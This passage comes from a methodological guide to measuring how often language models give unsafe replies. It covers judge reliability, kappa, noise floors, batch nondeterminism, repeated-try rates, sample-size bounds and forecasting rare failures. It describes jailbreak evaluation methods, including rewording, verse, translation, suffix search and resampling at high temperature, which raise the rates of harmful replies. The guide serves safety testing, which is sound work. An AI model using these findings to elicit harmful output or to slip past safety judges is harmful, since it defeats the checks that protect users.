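With 50 harmful replies, each reply is two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise is only five replies. The HarmBench classifier's rise is 12 replies, which is harder to dismiss as chance. LLaMA Guard missed no more harm in stories, but its false alarm rate was higher, at 18 percent compared with 12 percent.

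Language has a similar effect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated the same replies from English into five languages and had six general models judge all six versions. They measured each judge's consistency across languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when consistency is perfect. For replies about violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.86 to 0.99 when the judges decided whether a reply was a refusal, but only 0.37 to 0.80 when they decided whether it was safe. Translation errors could explain part of the inconsistency, but a multilingual test's refusal rates are probably more reliable than its rates of unsafe help.

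A judge's general ability in a language isn't a good guide to how well it judges safety in that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one was not always the best in another. The small model Tiny-Aya had the top score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst safety judge in Korean. On judging tasks more generally, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes an earlier study of five judges in 25 languages, where chance-corrected agreement averaged only about 0.3. Agreement was even lower in languages with little training data.

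Reply length seems to affect safety judgments less than people fear. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened one model's replies without changing their meaning, its win rate on safety changed by less than 2.5 points for all eleven judges. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) looked only at refusals and found that longer ones got slightly higher harm scores, with a correlation of 0.21. The study didn't vary length, so something else about the longer refusals may explain the correlation.

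An apology had a larger effect. Adding one to a model's replies raised that model's share of wins by more than 2 points with eight of the eleven judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Command R, another judge, marked apologies down. These judges are older models and were choosing the safer of two replies, so the effect may be a different size for a current judge that labels one reply at a time. The judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the most resistant to such changes, so a tester should check the judge directly by adding an apology to a few dozen harmful replies and counting how many labels change.

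### Checking the judge against people

The human-labelled sample should include replies from every type of wording and every target model. The labellers need to be able to read the language of the replies, and they shouldn't see the judge's labels. Unsafe replies are usually rare, so a small random sample may contain only one or two. It's better to sample separately from the replies the judge labelled unsafe and those it labelled safe.

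The tester then has to scale the results back up. Suppose the judge flagged 20 of 420 slang replies as unsafe. People check all 20, along with 50 of the other 400, and find one harmful reply among the 50. Since they checked one in eight of the unflagged replies, the judge may have missed about eight harmful ones, although an estimate from a single case is very rough. Doing the same for each type of wording shows whether the judge misses more harm or raises more false alarms in some types than in others.

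Pooled figures hide this difference. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found studies that judged many languages but reported reliability only for the whole dataset. Comparing the total number of replies labelled unsafe is an even weaker check. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that, in a sample of 300 replies in ten languages, people labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. They must have disagreed on at least 14 replies, but could have disagreed on many more.

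A judge that does well on one set of replies may not do well on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on replies to various attacks and found that many judges performed near chance, despite good scores on ordinary validation data. Optimised attacks can produce stranger replies than a paraphrase does, so this is probably close to a worst case. Still, a new target model or type of wording calls for checking the judge on a new sample.

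Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two judges. It equals (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)), where p(o) is the observed agreement and p(e) is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which Ganguli and colleagues used for their raters, has the same form. Without the correction for chance, two judges who both call nearly everything safe would seem to agree well even if neither read the replies.

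In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku each labelled the same 35,040 replies as refusal, partial help or compliance. The paper's table, below, covers 35,005 of them.

| Llama's label | Claude: refusal | Claude: partial | Claude: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 | 30,453 |
| Partial | 197 | 1,842 | 558 | 2,597 |
| Compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 | 1,955 |
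| **Total** | **28,136** | **3,954** | **2,915** | **35,005** |

The judges agreed on the 31,192 replies along the diagonal, so p(o) is 0.891. Multiplying the two judges' shares for each label and adding the products gives p(e). Llama called 87.0 percent of the replies refusals and Claude 80.4 percent, so the product for refusals is 0.699. The other two labels add 0.008 and 0.005, so p(e) is 0.712. Kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62.

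The table shows that the judges often disagreed about which replies complied, the ones that matter most, even though people often describe a kappa of 0.62 as substantial agreement. At least one judge labelled 3,453 replies as compliance, but both did so for only 1,417 of them, or 41 percent. Claude labelled 940 replies as compliance that Llama labelled as refusals. A tester should publish the whole table along with kappa.

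Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two judges each flag two of 100 replies as unsafe, and only one reply is flagged by both, they agree on 98 percent of the replies, yet kappa is only 0.49. Kappa can therefore be low for a type of wording that gets few unsafe replies, even if the judge is no worse at scoring those replies. This is another reason to compare missed harm and false alarms directly.

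### Measuring the noise floor

With a judge whose errors are known, the tester can measure how much labels change when the wording doesn't. The procedure is simple:

1. Keep the system prompt, temperature, length limit and judge the same throughout.
2. Send the canonical wording of each request once, and then again as many times as there are variants.
3. Count the requests that got a safe reply the first time but an unsafe one in at least one repeat. This is the noise floor.
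4. Count the requests that got a safe reply the first time but an unsafe one in at least one variant.
5. Subtract the first count from the second.

Suppose a test has 200 requests and four variants of each. Four repeats of the canonical wording make 9 requests newly unsafe, and the four variants make 27. The estimated effect of wording is the difference, 18 requests, or 9 percent of the total. Both counts must come from the same number of tries. The calculation doesn't show which 18 of the 27 requests the wording affected. To find out for a particular request, the tester has to run both wordings many times.

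A floor measured only on the canonical wording can mislead when replies are sampled at random. Let *p* be the elicitation probability for the canonical wording and *q* the one for a variant. The floor is the probability that two replies to the canonical wording get different labels, which is 2p(1 − p). The probability that one reply to each wording gets different labels is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0, the floor is 42 percent, but labels differ between the two wordings only 30 percent of the time. The variant therefore seems to have had no effect, although it eliminated every unsafe reply.

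Repeating the variant as well solves the problem. Average the rate of label changes within each wording, and subtract that from the rate between them:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 = (p − q)²

The result is zero only if the two wordings have the same elicitation probability. In the example it is 0.09, the square of 0.3. The fraud grid already includes five replies per variant, so calculating this figure requires no extra runs. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the canonical wording and found a floor of zero.

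### Seeds and temperature

*The Instability of Safety* is the most detailed study of this chance variation. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the 20 replies received more than one label for 18 to 28 percent of prompts.

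That range combines the effects of temperature and chance. The table separates them by giving the percentage of prompts whose label changed among five replies at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

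Some of these changes are to or from partial help, which has its own label. Counting partial help as compliance lowers the average flip rate across all 20 replies from 24.9 to 17.8 percent, and counting it as refusal lowers the rate to 11.4 percent. The variation was also concentrated in certain requests. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

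A single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.4 percent of the time. Using three replies raised this to 95.0 percent, and using ten raised it to 97.8 percent. With the temperature fixed, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies from 94.2 percent of the time at temperature 1 to 97.7 percent at temperature 0. Three replies matched it at least 97 percent of the time. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt.

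Three replies are a reasonable minimum for finding a model's usual behaviour, but too few for finding rare failures. If 2 of 20 replies are harmful, the majority label is still refusal, so a single refusal counts as a correct measurement. At an elicitation probability of 0.1, three replies would include a harmful one only 27 percent of the time. The majority label also comes from the same replies and the same judge, so matching it doesn't mean the label is right.

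### Why temperature zero isn't always repeatable

Replies can vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server that processes several users' prompts in one batch may add the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

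In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kadadekar (2026) measured how batching affects refusals. Three small open models answered the same prompts at temperature zero, alone and in batches of up to 32. The labels assigned by an automatic scorer changed 0.51 percent of the time on safety prompts and 0.14 percent on ordinary test questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the rest were scoring mistakes, such as labeling a rephrased refusal as something else. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

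A larger comparison of 15 models found rates from 0 to 2.39 percent, but it used automatic scoring without this kind of check, so the true rates may be considerably lower. To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 apparent changes on a single type of graphics processor. With the standard software, 22 of the labels changed again, but none did with a setting that keeps the calculations the same for every batch size. This is strong evidence that calculations varying with batch size caused those changes, for these small models and this software. The 0.16 percent rate is less certain because it depends on one reviewer.

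Zhou and colleagues found no label changes at temperature zero, while *The Instability of Safety* found them for 5 to 12 percent of prompts. More varied text alone can't explain the difference. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 almost never gave exactly the same reply twice, yet its labels never changed. In the other study, Llama gave identical replies for 73 percent of prompts, but its labels still changed for 5 percent.

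Differences in the requests and labels are a more likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and labelled replies only by whether they gave usable harmful help, so small changes in the text rarely changed the label. *The Instability of Safety* included many borderline requests, such as those about copyright, and used three labels, which gave replies more ways to change label. The models also differed, and smaller ones may respond less consistently to borderline requests.

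The judge may also have added some changes by labeling two slightly different versions of the same hedged answer differently, the sort of mistake that accounted for most of Kadadekar's 63 apparent changes. *The Instability of Safety* argues that judge noise isn't responsible because identical Llama replies almost always got identical labels, but this shows only that the judge labels identical text consistently. When the paper kept only replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. It treats the drop as the most that judge noise could explain, but this leaves out mistakes that both judges make.

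Testers therefore can't use one study's noise floor for another study. Those who run an open model can fix the batch size or use the batch-independent setting, although a product that doesn't use that setting may behave differently. Those who test a commercial model can't control what else the server is processing, but they can send the repeats and the variants in mixed order over the same period, so that changes in the server's load affect both alike. They can then read a sample of the replies whose labels changed.

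## Summary figures and how many prompts are enough

A tester still has to turn the judge's labels into a figure that people can act on. Several figures are standard, and the same labels can give 8 percent on one and 40 percent on another.

### Four rates from the same labels

The mean rate is the share of all replies that are unsafe, counting every request and wording equally. It estimates how often users would get unsafe help if they made each request in each wording equally often. A company that knows how its users phrase requests can weight each wording by how often they use it.

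The worst-wording rate is the unsafe rate of the single wording that did worst. It matters when one wording could spread, for instance because somebody posts it on a forum. The union rate is the share of requests that get an unsafe reply to at least one wording. It measures how often a persistent person could get an unsafe reply by trying every wording in the test. The at-least-one-in-*k* rate is the share of requests that get at least one unsafe reply when the tester sends the same text *k* times. It applies to someone who keeps asking for a new reply.

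Suppose a test has 100 requests, each worded five ways, with one reply to each version, and 40 of the 500 replies are unsafe. The mean rate is 8 percent, but the other rates depend on how the 40 unsafe replies are spread across the requests and wordings.

| Where the 40 unsafe replies fall | Mean (%) | Worst wording (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 requests fail in all five wordings | 8 | 8 | 8 |
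| 40 requests fail once each, 8 in every wording | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 40 requests fail once each, all in the same wording | 8 | 40 | 40 |

If the same eight requests fail under all five wordings, wording makes no difference and the developer has eight requests to fix. If all the failures come from one wording, training on that wording may help. If 40 requests each fail under only one wording, with the failures spread evenly across the five, no request or wording stands out, and a test with a single wording would miss 32 of the 40.

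Papers sometimes use the same name for different rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that one jailbreak study uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack text works, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best text. For the table's middle row, the first definition would give 40 percent and the second 8 percent.

The worst-wording rate also tends to be too high, because a wording is more likely to come out worst if chance has raised its measured rate. If five wordings all have a true failure rate of 8 percent and each is tested on 100 requests, with independent failures, the highest measured rate will average about 11 percent. A tester can avoid this by using half the requests to find the worst wording and the other half to measure its rate.

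### What repeated tries do to a rate

If each try has an independent probability *p* of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 5 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. But a mean rate of 5 percent leads to 92 percent only if every request has the same chance of failing. If the model always fails on 5 requests in 100 and never on the rest, the rate stays at 5 percent however many times each request is tried. The tester therefore has to apply the formula to each request and then average the results.

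An experiment with Llama 2 in *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows the same effect. The researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

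In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table compares the result with a single reply at temperature 0.

| Model | Unsafe, single reply (%) | Unsafe at least once in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
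| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. With few tries, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 tries it gave harmful replies to more.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests at least once in 10,000 tries, even if the model never failed. False alarms probably don't explain most of the Llama-3.1-8B result, because they would have to be far more common on Llama's replies than on Olmo's, where the same judge flagged no reply for 82 percent of requests. Still, anyone who reports a rate over thousands of tries should have people read the flagged replies, especially when a request has only one or two.

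### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as doctors use survival among a drug trial's patients to estimate survival among future patients. Three things define that quantity: the criteria for success, the distribution of requests the test is meant to represent, and the test conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can do. The rule for combining several tries into one result also determines which rate the tester is estimating.

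Comparing two success rates is sound if they measure comparable quantities and each test is a valid measure of its own quantity. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading, however many patients took part. The paper shows that jailbreak research often makes this kind of comparison.

One study reported that its method, which varies a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89 percent of requests with Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 percent for the suffix search of Zou and colleagues. But the new method had 392 tries per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and the suffix search had one. Over 392 tries, even a request with a 1 percent chance per try would succeed 98 percent of the time. A fairer comparison would give the suffix search 392 tries too, using the suffixes it produced while searching.

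Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with plain requests sent once. With Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31 percent of the time and the best method 88 percent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that sending the plain requests 50 times at temperature 2 raised their success rate to 83 percent. The two tests used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap means little. A new method should at least beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

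The requests can also fail to represent what the test claims to measure. In that comparison of 17 methods, the "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* checked ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Comparing categories of harm can also mislead, because one category may contain easier requests. That comparison makes more sense when each category's requests come from real use, since the rates then describe what happens in practice.

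Then there is judge error. If α is the true unsafe rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

measured rate = α × (share of unsafe replies caught) + (1 − α) × (share of safe replies wrongly flagged)

Suppose two models both give unsafe replies half the time, and the judge labels 80 percent of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of safe ones, so the measured unsafe rate is 60 percent. For the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same for both models. The paper cites a real case of uneven errors from an earlier report, in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that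 mistake with other models.

A tester who has checked the judge against people can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If 1 percent of replies are unsafe, a judge that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe replies will flag 2.9 percent of all replies, and about two thirds of those flags will be false alarms. But if the judge actually flagged 2.9 percent of safe replies, a model that never failed could produce the same result. For the newest models, it's usually better to have people read every flagged reply than to rely on the formula.

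The examples in *Comparison requires valid measurement* involve old models, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Few published comparisons between separate studies would meet the paper's conditions. A comparison of wordings within one grid meets them more easily, because the requests, settings and number of tries are the same in every column. The tester must still show that the variants kept their meaning and that the judge is equally accurate on them. The conditions don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples, since a single confirmed failure is informative without a rate.

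### How many requests

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 300 clean prompts, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean prompts. For the 370 requests that Zhou and colleagues repeated without a new failure, 3/n gives 0.8 percent. They report 1.0 percent because they use the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.

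The bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the prompts, and only if the draws were independent. Writing 60 requests in five wordings each makes 300 prompts, but they aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request in one wording will probably refuse it in the others. If none of the 300 gets an unsafe reply, the tester can safely conclude that fewer than 3/60, or 5 percent, of such requests would fail in at least one of the five wordings. The mean rate can't be higher than this union rate, so the 5 percent bound holds for it too. A bound of 3/300 would be right only if each wording were as informative as a new request.

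The fraud grid collects 1,140 replies to harmful requests, and 3/1,140 is about 0.3 percent. But the grid has only 12 different harmful requests, and the exact formula for 12 gives 22 percent. Even if the test finds no failures, the company could still be wrong about one fraud request in five. The 22 percent figure also assumes the company picked the 12 at random from the fraud requests it cares about, but it wrote them to fill a table.

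When some replies are unsafe, the tester can find the uncertainty by resampling whole requests, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Keep all the replies to each request together, in every wording.
2. From the 60 requests, draw 60 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the rate of interest from the requests drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results.
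5. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

Suppose 6 of the 60 requests get unsafe replies in all five wordings and the others never do. The mean unsafe rate is 10 percent. Resampling by request gives a range of about 3 to 18 percent, but treating the 300 replies as independent gives about 7 to 13 percent. If the 30 unsafe replies instead came from 30 different requests, resampling by request would give about 7.5 to 12.5 percent, slightly narrower than the range for independent replies.

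Zhou and colleagues resampled the requests 5,000 times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the union rate exceeded the worst-wording rate by 12.9 points, with a range of 9.5 to 15.7. That range reflects how the gap might vary with other requests of the same kind, but not with other wordings, because every resample used the same five.

To compare two wordings, the tester calculates both rates from each resample and records the difference. Requests that are near-duplicates or share a template should also stay together. Resampling doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample gives a rate of zero and the range is zero to zero. In that case, the tester uses the 3/n bound instead.

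For the mean rate, a new request is usually worth more than another reply to an old one. If *r* is the number of replies per request, the uncertainty (as a variance) is roughly

variance between requests / n + variance within requests / (n × r)

Increasing *r* reduces only the second term. Extra replies are necessary, however, for measuring the noise floor or an at-least-one-in-*k* rate.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

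A widely used model may answer billions of prompts, and nobody can label that many replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate how a model would behave on many more prompts than a test contains.

They begin with the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, which can be informative even when every sampled reply was a refusal. A prompt that gets harmful help once in 1,000 tries is closer to failing than one that gets it once in a billion. If *n* users each send one prompt, the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of them gets the harmful reply, is

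1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over all *n* prompts. With 30,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 95 percent, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test may contain none of those. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each probability to a score:

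ψ = −log(−log p)

One method takes the ten highest scores and plots the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high against each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line. The method fits a line to them and extends it to higher scores, which fewer prompts reach.

Suppose the line puts the highest probability at about 0.1 percent among 100 prompts and about 1 percent among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of *p* has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in prompts also shrinks the logarithm by a third. The line therefore predicts about 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

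To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

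When the method used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

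A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent would count as close if the truth were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02, so most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities.

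In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked the replies for a key word from the harmful answer. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

These forecasts all assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and note that attackers may adapt. A forecast based on paraphrases can therefore apply to more paraphrases from the same source, but not to verse or a language that the test left out.

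Later work suggests that the method can fail even on prompts with ordinary variety. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection, measuring the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 63, although they chose that example to illustrate a large error.

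Such errors can arise when a test set misses a rare kind of prompt. In another experiment, on getting a model to reveal a password, optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the set contains none, the line describes only the common prompts, and the highest later scores come from a kind of prompt that was never tested. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the others, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

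The password experiment was designed to make the forecast usually fail, so it shows how the method can fail but not how often. The toxic prompts are better evidence, though they come from one collection and don't involve refusals. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat such a forecast as a safety margin.

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the large number of samples needed to measure very small probabilities. They sample replies from a copy of the model altered to comply more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

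A test of 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests found that rewording can change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A tester who sampled a few thousand replies to the original would almost certainly have seen no harmful ones, and so would have had no warning about that rewrite.

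Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. They call the rest unseen queries, but they seem to have split the rewrites at random, without keeping those of one request together. Each request had 25 rewrites, so practically every request would have had some in both parts. The result is encouraging for predicting new paraphrases of known requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new requests and no evidence about new kinds of wording.

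Any failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long replies to artificial prompts, and the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They warn against treating their figures as estimates for real use.

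### What a curve of new failures can show

A tester can also plot how many requests have failed at least once as the number of wordings grows. If the curve flattens, adding more wordings of the same sort mostly produces failures on requests that have already failed. The order of the wordings affects the curve's shape, so the tester should average over all possible orders.

The end of the averaged curve is easy to calculate. If *s* is the number of requests that failed in exactly one of *m* wordings, the last wording adds on average

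s / m

new failures. In the example with 100 requests and five wordings, this is 0 when the same eight requests fail every time and 40/5 = 8 when 40 requests fail once each. The first curve was flat from the second wording on, while the second is still climbing as fast as it began. A sixth wording of the same sort would probably find slightly fewer new failures than the formula gives, because the averaged curve can't get steeper.

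The average can hide an unusual wording. If all 40 failures come from one of the five wordings, *s*/*m* is still 8, so the tester should also check the count for each wording. Repeating the same text can also make the curve rise, so the plot needs a second curve for an equal number of repeats.

A curve always reaches 100 percent of the failures found, because the last wording completes the set. Zhou and colleagues found that three of their five wordings recovered 85 percent of the failures that all five found, but they stress that this figure describes only those five wordings. A flat curve doesn't show how a model would respond to other types of wording or to requests that aren't in the test. Qwen3-Max did well on prose but badly on verse, so a curve built from prose paraphrases could have been flat and still missed most of its failures.

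### When to stop

Since no number of prompts rules out an untried kind of wording, a stopping rule can only say when a test has done what its designers set out to do. A workable rule has four parts:

1. Before testing, write down which requests the test represents, which classes of wording it covers, which rate matters and how high that rate may be. Choose the number of requests from the last of these. To show that fewer than 5 percent of requests fail, the test needs at least 60, and more if it may find a few failures.
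2. Run every class of wording on every request and its harmless twin.
3. Within each class, add wordings in small batches. Move on when two batches in a row leave *s*/*m*, minus the same figure for repeats, below a level chosen in advance, such as 1 percent of the requests.
4. Give an adaptive tester a fixed budget. If it finds failures with a class that isn't on the list, add the class and run it on every request. Stop when it spends a full budget without finding one.

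The 1 percent and the two batches are matters of judgement, and a test for a more serious harm should be stricter. For the fraud category, increasing the harmful requests from 12 to 60 would raise the total from 2,280 replies to 11,400. Labelling them would still cost only about $80, but checking the variants would take about 56 hours. A company that can't spare that much time should reduce the number of wordings before the number of requests, and say which classes it left out.

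Testers shouldn't stop just because the results look good. A model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. If a tester runs ten batches of 300 on that model and reports only a clean one, the chance of getting at least one clean batch is about 40 percent. A tester who wants to check the results after each of four batches can replace the bound 3/n with 4.4/n, which divides the 5 percent risk of error among the four checks.

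If the model has clearly exceeded the limit, there is little reason to finish the test, and the developer can fix the model. The next test needs new requests, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

### What to report

Readers can judge a failure rate only if the people who measured it state the following:

- the model's exact version, the dates of the test, the system prompt, the temperature, the length limit, and whether any filters or classifiers were active;
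- where the requests came from, how many there were in each category and at each level of severity, and whether they had appeared in public;
- the classes of wording they tried and left out, who or what wrote the variants, and how many failed the check on meaning;
- whether they chose the wordings in advance or adapted them to the model's replies;
- their definitions of refusal and unsafe compliance, who or what judged the replies, and how much harm the judge missed and wrongly flagged for each model and type of wording;
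- the exact formula for the rate, including whether it counts attempts or requests, and how many tries each request had;
- the noise floor for the same number of tries;
- the rate of refusals for harmless twins in the same wordings;
- the range of uncertainty, and whether they resampled by request or by reply;
- the stopping rule, and every batch they ran, including any that they discarded.

They should also release the label of every reply, with the request and wording it belongs to, even if they have to withhold the texts. Anyone can then use those labels to calculate all four rates and resample by request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that correcting a published rate afterwards is often impossible without such detailed records, so its researchers had to run their own experiments.
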